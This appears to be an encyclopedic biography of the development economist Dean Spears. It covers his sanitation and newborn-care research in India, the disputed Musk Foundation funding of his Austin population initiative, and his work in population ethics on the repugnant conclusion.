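# Dean Spears: development economist and population researcher

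## Education, posts and the organisations he built

Dean Spears is an economist at the University of Texas at Austin. He became known for studying why so many children in rural India die young or grow up short, and he now works largely on how many people will live in the coming centuries and whether the number matters. Most readers will know him from *After the Spike* (2025), a book for general readers that he wrote with the economist Michael Geruso.

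Three terms come up throughout his work. An externality is a harmful or beneficial effect that one person's action or existence has on others who did not choose it. Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, ever live. Depopulation is a fall in population, generation after generation, because deaths exceed births.

Spears's research on sanitation and his research on world population are more closely related than they look. Germs from one household's waste sicken the child next door, which is an externality, as are a coal plant's smoke and carbon dioxide. Any estimate of how much to spend on the climate has to assume how many people will be alive later and how to count their welfare. His January 2022 CV, *Dean Spears*, on the site of the labour-economics institute IZA, lists papers on each of these subjects by 2018.

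### Oklahoma, Princeton, Delhi

Spears won a Truman Scholarship, a US award for students who plan careers in public service, in 2004. The following year he completed a bachelor's and a master's degree together at the University of Oklahoma's School of International and Area Studies. He then earned a master's in public affairs in 2007 and a PhD in economics in 2013, both at Princeton. Academic Tree's *Dean Spears, Ph.D* page lists his dissertation as *Essays in the economics of sanitation and human capital in developing countries* and his adviser as the health economist Anne Case. Users edit that site, so the entry is decent evidence but not an official record, though the title fits what he was publishing at the time.

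Before he turned to sanitation, Spears wrote about how poor people make decisions. One paper from 2011 argued that economic choices made in poverty wear down self-control, and others drew on evidence from El Salvador, India and Cape Town. The World Bank's *Dean Spears* page, a short biography from his doctoral years, describes sanitation in India as a recent focus and says he split his time among Princeton, Delhi and Sitapur, a rural district of the north Indian state of Uttar Pradesh.

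His Indian posts overlapped with his doctorate. He was a visiting economist at the Delhi School of Economics from 2011 to 2015, then took a visiting post at the Delhi centre of the Indian Statistical Institute in 2015. Between 2012 and 2014 he was also a part-time consultant to the World Bank, which published the first version of his best-known sanitation paper as a working paper. In 2015 and 2016 he worked in the National Rapid Action Learning Unit of the Swachh Bharat Mission, the Indian government's campaign to end open defecation. In 2017 he and the demographer Diane Coffey published *Where India Goes*, a book about toilets that villagers had abandoned. He also taught at Princeton in the summers of 2014 and 2015 and in the spring of 2016.

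### r.i.c.e.

The Research Institute for Compassionate Economics, written r.i.c.e., began among Princeton graduate students. According to his World Bank biography, Spears started it with two others. His CV lists him as founding executive director from 2013, the year he finished his PhD. The biography describes him as a PhD candidate, so the three had started the institute by 2013 at the latest, and quite possibly a year or more earlier.

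The biography does not name the other two founders. Coffey is the obvious guess for one of them, since she took her PhD at Princeton and now runs the organisation jointly with Spears. r.i.c.e.'s *A Small Tribute to Uwe Reinhardt*, a former student's memorial to a Princeton health economist, places Spears in the same student offices as John Papp and Mike Geruso. Papp later wrote with Coffey and Spears about short-term labour migration from north Indian villages, and Geruso later worked with Spears on sanitation and population. The shared offices show how early this group of collaborators formed, though they don't show that either man was a founder.

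r.i.c.e. describes itself on its *Dean Spears* page as a research nonprofit whose core concern is children in rural north India. It studies subjects including early-life care, sanitation, air pollution, maternal health and social inequality. Much of the work has consisted of repeated household surveys in villages about who owns a latrine and who uses it.

Most of the early money came from the Gates Foundation. The IZA CV lists $260,000 for sanitation research and advocacy from 2013 to 2015, just under $1.4 million to r.i.c.e. for 2015 to 2019, and $279,817 to Coffey and Spears for sanitation policy from 2018 to 2021. USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, gave a smaller amount.

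The organisation had mostly done research, but its next large funder paid it to run a health service. In November 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell made a five-year grant of $2.4 million, more than the three Gates grants combined, for a programme that cares for low-birthweight babies, according to GiveWell's *September 2023 updates* (2023). The programme centres on kangaroo mother care, in which the mother keeps a small newborn warm against her skin and gets help with breastfeeding.

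The plan had been to evaluate that service formally. But in late 2023 India extended its approval requirement for foreign-funded research from biomedical projects to any project that measured health outcomes. According to GiveWell's *r.i.c.e. — Newborn Care Program Focused on Kangaroo Mother Care (November 2022)*, the two organisations agreed in August 2024 to suspend the evaluation, for which the grant had set aside $111,423, and to spend the remaining $70,000 of that on running the programme. The change presumably did not harm the babies, but it left less evidence of how many of them the programme saves.

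### Austin and the Population Wellbeing Initiative

Spears joined the economics department at Austin as an assistant professor in the spring of 2017. The next year he and Josephine Duh won the Austin Robinson Memorial Prize, which the Royal Economic Society gives for the best paper in *The Economic Journal* by authors within five years of their PhDs. In their paper, they examined whether less disease could partly explain why Indians were eating fewer calories as they grew richer, since a body fighting infections needs more food.

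The University of Texas at Austin's *Dean Spears* page now lists him as an associate professor. The historian Quinn Slobodian mentions in passing that Spears got tenure in 2023, in *Elon Musk wants us to have more children* (2024), a critical essay in the *New Statesman*. Several institutional pages, including the one at r.i.c.e., still list his old title. Coffey and Geruso also hold posts at Austin, so a good part of the Princeton circle is together again there.

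In 2021 a $10 million gift to the university's Population Research Center funded a new group, the Population Wellbeing Initiative (PWI), with Spears as director. The gift made up about three quarters of the research funding he had led or co-led, which his CV totals at a little over $13 million. The center's *Institutes and Centers* page describes PWI as a network that studies fertility, parenting and the future of population growth, along with population ethics as a tool for judging policy.

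The Population Wellbeing Initiative is a network. Its *People* page lists 26 people, many of whom have jobs at other universities. Most are economists or demographers. Seven are philosophers, which is a lot for a population centre, and they include Mark Budolfson, the assistant director, and Christian Tarsney, who works on how to weigh tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes. The managing director, Kevin Kuruc, compares the innovation that larger populations add with the harm they do to the environment. Spears co-supervised Kuruc's PhD, and the page also lists three more of his former doctoral students and several people from r.i.c.e.

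A second, much smaller grant came in the same year. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort), funded Spears and Budolfson for a project called "Population decline on the horizon". Spears's IZA CV lists the grant as $318,000 over 2021 to 2023, while Slobodian reports $383,000. The CV figure is probably more reliable, since it comes from the recipient.

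### The Musk Foundation gift

The CV attributes the $10 million to an "anonymous private foundation". On 14 August 2023 Bloomberg identified it as the Musk Foundation, the charity of the Tesla and SpaceX chief Elon Musk. According to the opening of the report, reproduced on the news blog Joe.My.God., the foundation's tax filings recorded $10 million to the University of Texas at Austin in 2021 to "support research programs" but did not mention PWI. Bloomberg linked the payment to the new group through interviews with more than a dozen demographers. The university declined to comment and cited Texas law on donor privacy, according to The College Fix, a campus news site. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Foundation Made One Of Its Biggest Ever Donations. See Details* (2023) reports that Bloomberg also found that Musk had paid for a two-day PWI conference in October 2022 and that the group had not told the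 academics who flew in that he was funding it.

In 2023 the link was a good inference, and it has since been confirmed. The acknowledgements of *After the Spike* list the Musk Foundation, and the Austin Chronicle, which interviewed Spears about the book, reported the donation as fact, along with Musk's one comment on it, "I care very much."

Critics have made two complaints about the money, and it helps to keep them apart, because one is much better supported than the other.

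The better criticism concerns disclosure. In September 2023 Spears published an essay in the *New York Times* on the coming fall in population. Nater (2023), in *Revealed*, pointed out that neither the essay, the draft paper behind it nor PWI's website mentioned Musk's funding. Starkey (2025), in *Editor's Note, September 2025*, found that the interviews and opinion pieces around the book didn't mention it either. The media scholar Dave Karpf observes in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb* that the book itself never mentions Musk, the most vocal advocate of higher birth rates. Donor-privacy law may well explain why the university didn't name Musk, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving him out of an essay published a month after Bloomberg had named him.

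The other complaint is that the funding influenced the research. Population Matters' *After the Spike* (2025) calls the book's arguments closer to ideology than to reason, "perhaps explained by their sources of funding". Bloomberg returned to the subject in June 2024. Its reporter, Sophie Alexander, wrote in posts reproduced by Joe.My.God. (2024) that experts had called the work "not good demography" and that it lent respectability to some of Musk's bogus talking points. These charges are serious, but neither identifies a result that would have been different with another donor, and the quality of the demography doesn't depend on who paid for it. The campaigners also have an interest in the debate, since Population Matters and Population Connection, for which Nater and Starkey write, both want a smaller world population.

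Spears was publishing on population ethics by 2017, four years before the gift, and Longview was paying for work on population decline in the year the gift arrived, so Musk's money did not create the interest. But the IZA CV also lists a letter Spears published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2015, titled *A smaller human population in 2100 could importantly reduce the risk of climate catastrophe*. *After the Spike* argues instead that depopulation would come too late and do too little to help the climate much. Spears could have honestly changed his mind in the ten years between them, and the change does not prove that the gift influenced him. The more likely effect of the $10 million is that more people work on depopulation than otherwise would have, whatever they conclude.

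Spears and Musk also disagree about many things. Spears told the Austin Chronicle that he is pro-choice, that abortion bans are wrong and don't change the long-run path of birth rates, and that it is too early to argue for particular policies. In *Population collapse?*, an otherwise hostile review, Nater (2025) acknowledges that Spears defends free choice about having children and wants the population to level off rather than grow forever.

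He seems to have come closest to a public reply in the same interview. In 2025 Musk's Department of Government Efficiency shut down USAID and, with it, the Demographic and Health Surveys. Those household surveys are the main source on births and infant deaths in countries that don't register them fully, and Spears had relied on them for years. Asked what he would say to Musk, he answered, "Let's make sure the Demographic and Health Surveys are healthy." This was a pointed remark to make to his largest donor, but it didn't address whether Musk had any say over topics or hiring.

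### The Global Priorities Institute

Slobodian describes PWI as the best-funded North American outpost of effective altruism and of longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is among the most important things people can do now. He links it to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford, where the philosopher William MacAskill, longtermism's best-known advocate, worked.

Spears had a light tie to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). Its *Our team* page lists him as a Senior Research Affiliate, one of eleven affiliates in economics, nearly all of them with posts at other universities. The page gives no starting date, but he probably became an affiliate after January 2022, because his CV as of that month lists comparable ties to institutes in Stockholm and Princeton but only a 2019 talk at GPI. Kuruc and Tarsney, his colleagues at PWI, were also GPI affiliates.

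Spears organised a 29-author statement on population ethics, published in 2021, whose signatories included MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, then director of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). The institute's *History of GPI* page lists the statement among its publications, along with several papers Spears wrote with his Austin colleagues, including the long-range population projections of 2024. The institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025.

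## Sanitation, caste and newborn survival in India

Children in India are shorter, on average, than children in sub-Saharan Africa, although Indian families are richer. Economists call this the Asian enigma, and it bothers them because height is a good indicator of early health. Children who are often ill or underfed grow less, and short children tend to learn less at school and earn less as adults. Spears said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that children's average height is his favourite development statistic, ahead of GDP per person.

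His explanation starts with the lack of toilets. In India's 2005–06 national health survey, 55 percent of households said they used no toilet or latrine, while about a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa went without one. Faeces left in fields and lanes spread germs through hands, flies, food and water. A child who swallows the germs gets diarrhoea or worms, loses nutrients and uses energy fighting the infection. Repeated exposure may also inflame the gut so that it absorbs less food, even in a child who never looks ill. Mothers catch the same infections, which can make them thinner, and thin mothers have smaller babies.

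*Place and Child Health* (Hathi, Haque and colleagues, 2017), which Spears co-wrote, found that open defecation does more harm to children where people live closer together. Crowding makes it easier for germs to spread between neighbours. Rural India is densely populated and has too few toilets in use.

### Heights across countries

In *How Much International Variation in Child Height Can Sanitation Explain?* (2013), Spears analysed average child heights from 140 national surveys in 65 developing countries. The share of people who defecated in the open alone accounted for 54 percent of the variation in height. The number who did so per square kilometre accounted for 65 percent, which is consistent with the idea that neighbours' open defecation harms children. The pattern remained when GDP was held constant, and the difference between Nigeria's rate of open defecation (26 percent) and India's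 was associated with as large a difference in height as a quadrupling of GDP per person.

Countries differ in too many ways for 140 averages to establish causation. For the journal version, *Exposure to open defecation can account for the Indian enigma*, Spears (2020) studied about 170,000 individual children in India and sub-Saharan Africa. He measured each child's height in standard deviations from the average for healthy children of the same age and sex. Indian children were, on average, 0.146 standard deviations shorter than African children.

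Spears then asked how tall Indian children would be if they lived among as little open defecation as African children do. He sorted the children into eleven groups, one with no open defecation nearby and ten with rising densities of it. If 20 percent of African children but only 5 percent of Indian children fell into a group, he would count each Indian child in it four times. With every group reweighted this way, the Indian children's average height rose by 0.21 standard deviations, more than the whole gap. When he also matched the children on things like family size, wealth and parents' education, the gains ranged from 0.155 to 0.230.

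This shows that differences in sanitation are large enough to explain the gap if children who live with more open defecation are shorter because of it, but the reweighting can't establish that cause. In a regression with many more controls, including the mother's height, the predicted gain fell to 0.10, though the gap also shrinks to about 0.09 once the children's ages are matched. Using survey weights changes the gap too, putting the raw averages 0.28 apart, although Spears reports that his main result holds with them.

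The gap is also small. As Spears himself points out, it is at most a tenth of the shortfall in height between Indian children and healthy ones. Even if sanitation explained the entire Asian enigma, most of that shortfall would remain unexplained.

### The Maharashtra experiment

An experiment provides better evidence of causation. In 2004 the state government of Maharashtra, working with the World Bank, randomly chose 30 of 60 villages in Ahmednagar district to receive a national sanitation campaign first. Households in those villages could get a free brick pit latrine. A promoter also held village meetings that played on disgust and shame, for example by showing people how flies move from faeces to food.

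Hammer and Spears (2016) report in *Village sanitation and child health* that after about eighteen months, latrine ownership had reached 23 percent in the treated villages and 15 percent in the others. Children under five in the treated villages had gained 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations in height, or about 1.3 centimetres for a four-year-old. Children whose own households still had no latrine also gained height, as one would expect if neighbours' germs affect growth.

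Hammer and Spears acknowledge that the result may not apply well elsewhere. The government had planned to run the experiment in three districts but went ahead in only one, where more women could read and fewer infants died than in the other two. The programme also had a much larger effect on children who lived with a literate woman. Using that difference, Hammer and Spears predicted a gain of about 0.15 across rural India and only 0.04 in Nandurbar, the poorest of the three districts.

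A bigger worry is that the effect looks too large for the change that produced it, so the headline figure is probably an overestimate. Spears calculates that sanitation could explain the India–Africa gap only if ending open defecation in a village where everyone practises it added about 0.47 standard deviations. At that rate, eight more latrines per hundred households should add about 0.04. The campaign may also have persuaded some people to use latrines they already owned, but few households owned one. The experiment's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.61, which includes both the small effect and a very large one.

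### Hindu and Muslim neighbours

Spears and Michael Geruso also studied the effect of neighbours through a second puzzle. Indian Muslims are poorer than Hindus, yet fewer of their children die. *District-level religious composition and child health in India* cites child mortality of 11.3 percent for Muslims and 13.6 percent for Hindus from 1960 to 2006.

*Neighborhood Sanitation and Infant Mortality* (Geruso and Spears, 2015), the working paper for an article they published in 2018, reports that Muslims are 25 percentage points more likely than Hindus to use a latrine or toilet. A family with many Muslim neighbours is therefore exposed to fewer germs, whatever its own religion or wealth. If sanitation is behind the Muslim advantage in infant survival, Hindu babies in those neighbourhoods should benefit too. Infant mortality does fall for both groups as the Muslim share of a neighbourhood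 rises, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the article.

Moving from a place where everybody defecates in the open to one where nobody does is associated with a bigger difference in child mortality than moving from the poorest fifth of households to the richest, according to the abstract of a 2014 draft, reposted in *Sanitation and health externalities* (Campbell 2014).

Nobody assigned these families to their neighbourhoods, so something else about Muslim areas might protect babies. Other researchers have suggested diet, where mothers work, water supply and city living. Diet is a weak explanation, since what a Muslim family eats doesn't protect the Hindu baby next door. Water supply and city living are better candidates because neighbours share them. A randomised trial would settle the matter, but Geruso and Spears explain in *Online Appendix for "Neighborhood Sanitation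 and Infant Mortality"* why one would be hard to run. Infant deaths are rare enough that researchers would need a very large number of villages, and they would have to get villagers to use latrines.

### Why free latrines went unused

*Where India Goes*, Spears's 2017 book with Coffey, is about getting people to use latrines. The American Institute of Indian Studies gave the book its Joseph W. Elder Prize in the Indian Social Sciences.

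Coffey and Spears attribute open defecation in rural India to caste rather than poverty. Many poorer countries have much less of it, a simple latrine is affordable, and many rural Indians who have a working latrine at home still defecate in the open. Coffey and Spears point in particular to the problem of emptying latrine pits. In other developing countries, people empty a pit every few years or pay someone to do it. In rural India, many Hindus regard the job as so polluting that only members of the lowest castes can do it. Dalits, the people whom other castes treated as untouchable, have good reason to refuse work that has long marked them as inferior. Families who are unwilling to empty a pit themselves and can't easily hire someone to do it therefore avoid filling it.

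Using a national survey that asked households whether they practised untouchability, Spears and the economist Amit Thorat found that people were more likely to defecate in the open in villages where more of their neighbours said yes. Local norms seem to matter a great deal, and religion alone can't explain the behaviour. *Sanitation and Religion in South Asia* reports that 78 percent of rural Hindus in India defecated in the open, but only 12 percent of those in Bangladesh, where most of their neighbours are Muslim.

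*Where India Goes* appeared during the Swachh Bharat Mission, the latrine campaign of 2014 to 2019. In 2018 Coffey, Spears and colleagues returned to households that r.i.c.e. had surveyed in 2014 in Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh. The share of rural households with a latrine had risen from 37 to 71 percent, and the share of people defecating in the open had fallen from about 70 to 44 percent. That was fast progress by Indian standards, and more than a pessimistic reader of the book would have predicted. But 23 percent of people with a latrine at home still defecated in the open, the same share as in 2014. The campaign had reduced open defecation by building latrines, and had done little to persuade people who already owned one to use it. In October 2019 Prime Minister Narendra Modi declared rural India free of open defecation, which is very hard to reconcile with these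 figures from less than a year before.

### The trials that found no effect on growth

While Spears was arguing that sanitation affects height, three large randomised trials tested whether better sanitation improves children's growth. The two WASH (water, sanitation and hygiene) Benefits trials took place in Bangladesh and Kenya, and the SHINE trial in Zimbabwe. *The implications of three major new trials*, a consensus statement on them, reports that no WASH intervention affected growth in any of the three countries.

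*Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea* reports the Bangladesh trial, in which researchers assigned 5,551 pregnant women, in 720 clusters, to a control group or to one of six packages, including an upgraded latrine. After two years, children in the sanitation group had less diarrhoea but were no taller than the control group. Children who got food supplements were taller by 0.25 standard deviations. Nutrition also increased height in Kenya (by 0.13) and Zimbabwe (by 0.16). These results are awkward for Spears, especially the Bangladeshi one, because diarrhoea is supposed to be one of the ways germs stunt growth.

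Coffey and Spears replied in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2018. They mainly argued, as Spears also does in his 2020 paper, that the trials did not test their claim. Few adults in Bangladesh already defecated in the open, so the trial there replaced poor latrines with better ones. All three trials delivered their improvements to the households of pregnant women but not to most of their neighbours. If neighbours' germs cause much of the harm, one clean household in an otherwise unchanged village should gain little.

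This is a good answer for Bangladesh. It is weaker for Zimbabwe, where many of the families had no latrine before the trial, and Spears has to rely on the untreated neighbours and the sparse population. After Maharashtra, two trials treated whole Indian villages. Patil, Arnold and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of India's Total Sanitation Campaign on Defecation Behaviors*, studied Madhya Pradesh, and Clasen, Boisson and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of improved rural sanitation on diarrhoea and helminth infection*, randomised 100 villages in Orissa. Neither trial detected an effect on height, but neither campaign reduced open defecation by much, so they couldn't show what a large reduction would do. Spears is right about that, but it also means that nobody has managed to test his theory properly in the places where it predicts the largest effects.

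The most useful later evidence is *The dirty business of eliminating open defecation* (Cameron, Gertler and colleagues, 2022), which combined village-level experiments in India, Indonesia, Mali and Tanzania. The programmes raised the share of households with private sanitation by 7 to 39 percentage points. Children gained about 0.3 standard deviations in height once coverage in their village reached 50 to 75 percent, with no sign of further gains above that. Such a threshold would explain why improving scattered households achieves nothing. It is also another reason to doubt the size of the Maharashtra result, because only a few of the treated villages there passed 50 percent.

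Chakrabarti, Singh and Bruckner (2020), in *Association of Poor Sanitation With Growth Measurements Among Children in India*, found that children were shorter in places with worse sanitation at every age up to 18, but a correlation in a single survey is weak evidence of cause. On the whole, Spears seems to be right that a village's sanitation affects its children's growth. The trials are good evidence that upgrading one family's latrine does not affect growth, and food supplements would be a better way to spend money on child growth in the near term.

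Smoke, like germs, spreads from one household to the next. Spears wrote about pollution and climate change in India in *Air* (2019), a book for general readers. He argues that dirty air harms children in the villages of north India as well as in Delhi, and that governments have too often pretended to act instead of measuring the problem and enforcing rules. He focuses especially on coal because burning it damages both Indians' lungs and the climate.

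### Small babies in Bahraich

Even with African levels of sanitation, Indian children would be more than one standard deviation shorter than healthy children. Spears attributes part of this remaining gap to how families treat young mothers. He, Coffey and the economist Reetika Khera studied households in which two married brothers live together. The younger brother's wife ranks below the older brother's, does more of the work and eats later. The two women are equally tall, so they probably had similar childhoods, but the lower-ranking wife is thinner, and her children are more likely to be stunted or to die in their first month.

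Thin mothers tend to have small babies. *Understanding Demand for Healthcare Among Families of High-risk Newborns* (Siddiqui, Nair and Coffey, 2023) reports that low birthweight and prematurity are now the most common cause of child death in India. The problem is especially bad in Bahraich, a district of about 4 million people in Uttar Pradesh. Spears says a newborn there is more likely to die in the first month than the average newborn in any country.

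r.i.c.e. works there with a government medical college where about 30 babies are born each day. India already had good guidelines for kangaroo mother care, but the hospital didn't have the staff to follow them, and many small babies simply went home. In their appeal to funders, Population Health Insights and r.i.c.e. (2022) describe the solution, a private company that hires nurses and puts them to work in the public hospital.

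r.i.c.e.'s *Project on Breastfeeding and Newborn Care* explains what the nurses do. Each day one of them looks for babies who weigh under 1,800 grams or arrived before 36 weeks. If the doctors agree, mother and baby move to one of two wards with 17 beds between them. Most of these babies can't yet feed at the breast, so the nurses help mothers express milk and feed it by spoon or tube every two hours. They show parents how to tie the baby to the chest, and they track its weight and temperature. After the family leaves, nurses phone, daily for most babies under two weeks old, and visit those who aren't gaining weight.

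Between August 2021 and December 2023 the programme took in about 1,770 babies, and about one in ten died within a month. That count includes babies whose families left against medical advice; leaving them out could have made the death rate look lower. The programme takes in more boys than girls, which may mean some families are less willing to seek care for a daughter. Persuading families is a large part of the job, since many parents don't realise how much danger a small baby is in.

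### What it costs to save a life

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Spears estimated that the programme saves a life for about $4,300 or less. The programme cost about $5,000 a week and took in 11.5 babies a week, or roughly $430 per baby. He assumed that for every ten babies it takes in, it saves at least one who would otherwise have died.

GiveWell got a lower figure by a similar route. It estimated that 35 percent of these babies would die without the programme and that the programme prevents half of those deaths:

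$430 ÷ (0.35 × 0.50) ≈ $2,500 per death averted.

The most important assumption is the share of babies who would have died without the programme, which Spears can't observe. He put the death rate in the programme at 11 percent, so his estimate that it saves one in ten babies requires a death rate of at least 21 percent without it. The table keeps the cost at $430 and varies only the death rate without the programme.

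| Deaths per 100 babies without the programme | Lives saved per 100 | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | $10,750 |
| 21 | 10 | $4,300 |
| 25 | 14 | $3,070 |
| 33 | 22 | $1,950 |

Spears thinks the true figure is around a third, citing a study in Dhaka in which more than a quarter of babies in a comparable weight range died. The programme's records show deaths falling by about 80 percent after it began, but GiveWell doubted the before-and-after comparison and cut the effect to 50 percent. A 2016 review of trials found that kangaroo care reduced deaths by about a third, but those trials compared it with conventional hospital care, and in Bahraich the alternative was often no special care at all. Arya, Naburi and colleagues (2021), in *Immediate "Kangaroo Mother Care" and Survival of Infants with Low Birth Weight*, found fewer deaths when babies began kangaroo care at once than when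 they started out in a warming machine. So there is little doubt that the method works, but the size of its effect in this hospital is uncertain.

The cost per baby is also less certain than it looks. GiveWell's grant provides $2.22 million for five years of operations, or about $600 per baby at 61 babies a month. Intake may well grow and bring that down. But even at $600, Spears's estimate of one life saved per ten babies gives $6,000 per life, a smaller change than a slightly lower death rate makes in the table.

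GiveWell's *Ansh — Kangaroo Care Scaling Grant, Rajasthan, India (December 2024)* (2024) assesses another charity, Ansh, which provides kangaroo care without home visits or special wards for about $85 a baby. GiveWell assumed that only 12 percent of the babies Ansh serves would otherwise die, and again estimated a cost of about $2,500 per death averted. Babies have to be smaller or more premature to qualify in Bahraich, so more of them should be at risk, but the programme there costs five times as much per baby, so the difference in risk must be large for it to be as cost-effective. The evaluation that r.i.c.e. and GiveWell abandoned in 2024 would have compared Bahraich with two other public hospitals. GiveWell had expected much of the uncertainty to remain even then, because three hospitals are too few to separate the programme's effect from other differences between them.

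## Population ethics: how to value lives that may never be lived

The nurses in Bahraich care for babies who already exist, so it takes no theory to see why saving one is good. Climate policy is harder to judge because most of the people a hotter planet would harm don't exist yet, and what people do now partly determines how many ever will. In his 2015 letter, Spears argued that a smaller population would make climate catastrophe less likely. Whether a smaller population would be better overall is a separate question, since it would also mean that fewer people get to live.

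### Carbon prices

*Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, 2017) took up that question, with Spears as one of three lead authors. It used DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus in which economic activity produces emissions, emissions raise temperatures, and higher temperatures reduce the world's output. Cutting emissions costs people now and mostly benefits people later, and the model calculates the carbon price that best balances those costs and benefits.

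What counts as best depends on how one adds up wellbeing. The team ran DICE with several UN population projections, extended past 2100, using two approaches. The total approach, which is standard in climate economics, multiplied average wellbeing in each period by the number of people alive. The average approach ignored the number of people. Both gave less weight to later periods.

Replacing the UN's low population projection with its high one raised the best carbon price for 2025 by 85 percent under the total approach but only 5 percent under the average approach. A larger population emits more under both approaches, but most of the extra emissions come late. The total approach adds a reason to act immediately, because each degree of warming will hurt more people. Under the total approach, the choice of projection mattered about as much as whether future wellbeing was discounted by 0.1 or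 1.5 percent a year. Climate economists have argued about the discount rate for years but given population much less attention.

Whether a smaller population would be a good thing also depended on the approach. Moving from the UN's medium projection to its low one raised the value of the future by 0.6 percent on the average approach and cut it by about 60 percent on the total approach. People who recommend slower population growth as climate policy therefore need something like the average approach, but the leading climate models all use the total one. Scovronick and colleagues allow that a smaller population could still be better on the total approach if it made people much better off in ways that DICE leaves out. The direction of the result is more reliable than the 60 percent figure, which depends on the level the model sets for a life just worth living.

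### Total, average and critical-level views

Philosophers and economists have worked out several ways to rank populations of different sizes. Three of these start with a number for each person's lifetime wellbeing, where zero means a life no better or worse than one without any experiences. Total utilitarians add up everyone's wellbeing. Average utilitarians divide that sum by the number of people. Critical-level utilitarians subtract a threshold from each person's wellbeing before adding, so only wellbeing above the threshold counts in a life's favour. With a threshold of 5, a life at 7 adds 2 to the total and a life at 1 subtracts 4.

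In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out an uncomfortable implication of the total view. Ten billion people with wonderful lives, each at wellbeing 100, have a total wellbeing of 1,000 billion. If 2,000 billion people have lives barely worth living, each at wellbeing 1, their total is 2,000 billion. On the total view, the second population is better. However good the lives in the first population are, a large enough population with barely good lives would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and much of population ethics since then has been an attempt to avoid it.

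| View | 10 billion people at 100 | 2,000 billion people at 1 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 billion | 2,000 billion | The larger |
| Average | 100 | 1 | The smaller |
| Critical-level, threshold 5 | 950 billion | −8,000 billion | The smaller |

The average and critical-level views avoid the conclusion here, but both imply what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to create one miserable person than many people with positive wellbeing. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 5, creating ten people at wellbeing 1 counts as a loss of 40, while creating one person at −10 counts as a loss of only 15. On the average view, adding many people with modest lives can lower a high average more than adding one miserable person does.

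The principle of mere addition holds that adding a good life never makes a population worse. In *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, Franz and Spears (2020) give weak conditions under which a ranking of populations satisfies this principle exactly when it avoids the sadistic conclusion. Nathan Franz has also worked with Spears on long-run population growth. An influential review had called avoiding the sadistic conclusion the less controversial of the two requirements, but anyone who accepts Franz and Spears's conditions and thinks extra good lives sometimes make the world worse must also accept the sadistic conclusion.

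### "Repugnant Conclusions"

Spears's most ambitious argument in this field is that the average view and its rivals don't really avoid the repugnant conclusion either. Economists had defined the conclusion as a choice between two complete populations, with nobody else in existence. Nobody ever faces that choice, because everyone who has already died will still have lived, whatever people do now. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) therefore include people whom the choice doesn't affect, and ask which group it would be better to add to them.

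Suppose 1,000 people have a welfare level of −10 whatever anyone does. Adding 10 people at 100 raises average welfare to about −8.9, while adding 100,000 people at 1 raises it to about 0.9. Adding the many barely good lives is therefore better on the average view.

The total view gives the same answer in that example, but Spears and Budolfson also describe a case in which it doesn't. Ten people each have a wellbeing of −10, and the choice is between adding 10 people at 9 and adding 10,000 people at one millionth. Adding the good lives would bring the average to −0.5, and adding the barely good ones would bring it to about −0.01, so an average utilitarian has to choose the barely good lives. A total utilitarian would choose the good ones, because they would bring the total to −10 rather than −99.99.

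Their general proof covers many views at once. It needs four premises:

1. One can rank all populations consistently: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
2. It makes no difference which person has which life.
3. A small group can't dominate the ranking. If enough other people live at some level, the whole population is about as good as an equally large one in which everybody lives at that level. Spears and Budolfson call this Aggregation.
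4. When everyone within each population is equally well off, a larger population with better positive lives beats a smaller one with worse positive lives. (The proof also works if one assumes instead that any such population of good lives beats any such population of bad lives.)

Suppose a huge group of unaffected people have a welfare level of 0.5, and a barely good life has a level of 1. If we add any number of excellent lives, and the unaffected group is large enough, Aggregation implies that the result is worse than an equally large population with everyone at 0.6. If we instead add any number of terrible lives and a group at 1 that is even larger than the unaffected group, Aggregation implies that the result is better than an equally large population with everyone at 0.9. A larger population at 0.9 is better than a smaller one at 0.6, so adding the terrible and barely good lives is better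 than adding the excellent lives.

This is worse than what Parfit described, because it includes people who suffer terribly and need never have existed. Spears and Budolfson call it the very repugnant conclusion. The premises hold for the total view, the average view and the usual compromises between them.

The proof doesn't cover critical-level views, because they violate the premise about equal populations. Below the threshold, these views count more people as worse even if they are better off. The proof also doesn't cover views that give overriding importance to the worst-off, because they violate Aggregation. To include both kinds of view, Spears and Budolfson widen the definition again, so that the tiny benefits can go to existing people as well as to new ones. With that change, every ranking they know of in population economics implies that it can be better to create terrible lives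 than excellent ones, as long as enough other people each gain something trivial. They argue that if every view has such implications, the implications can't be a reason to reject any particular view.

One way to resist this argument is to point out how badly off the unaffected people have to be. If *m* people already have an average wellbeing of *b*, adding *n* people with wellbeing *u* changes the average by *n*(*u* − *b*)/(*m* + *n*). When *b* is higher than the wellbeing of a barely good life, adding barely good lives lowers the average, and a larger number of them can't be better than a smaller number of excellent lives. So an average utilitarian isn't committed to anything repugnant merely because billions of people have already died. Their lives would need to have been, on average, worse than barely worth living, which is possible but far from obvious. Spears and Budolfson can reply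 that their definition requires only a possible case, and that Parfit's enormous population is imaginary too.

A defender of the average view might also deny that this is Parfit's conclusion. Parfit compared a world of wonderful lives with a world of drab ones, but in the example with 1,000 miserable people, neither outcome is wonderful, and the extra people help by raising average wellbeing. Spears and Budolfson answer that the miserable people are equally badly off either way, so their existence can't make it any less repugnant to pass over the excellent lives. Average utilitarians need not accept this, since they judge the population as a whole, but it is hard to see why someone repelled by Parfit's case would be comfortable with this one.

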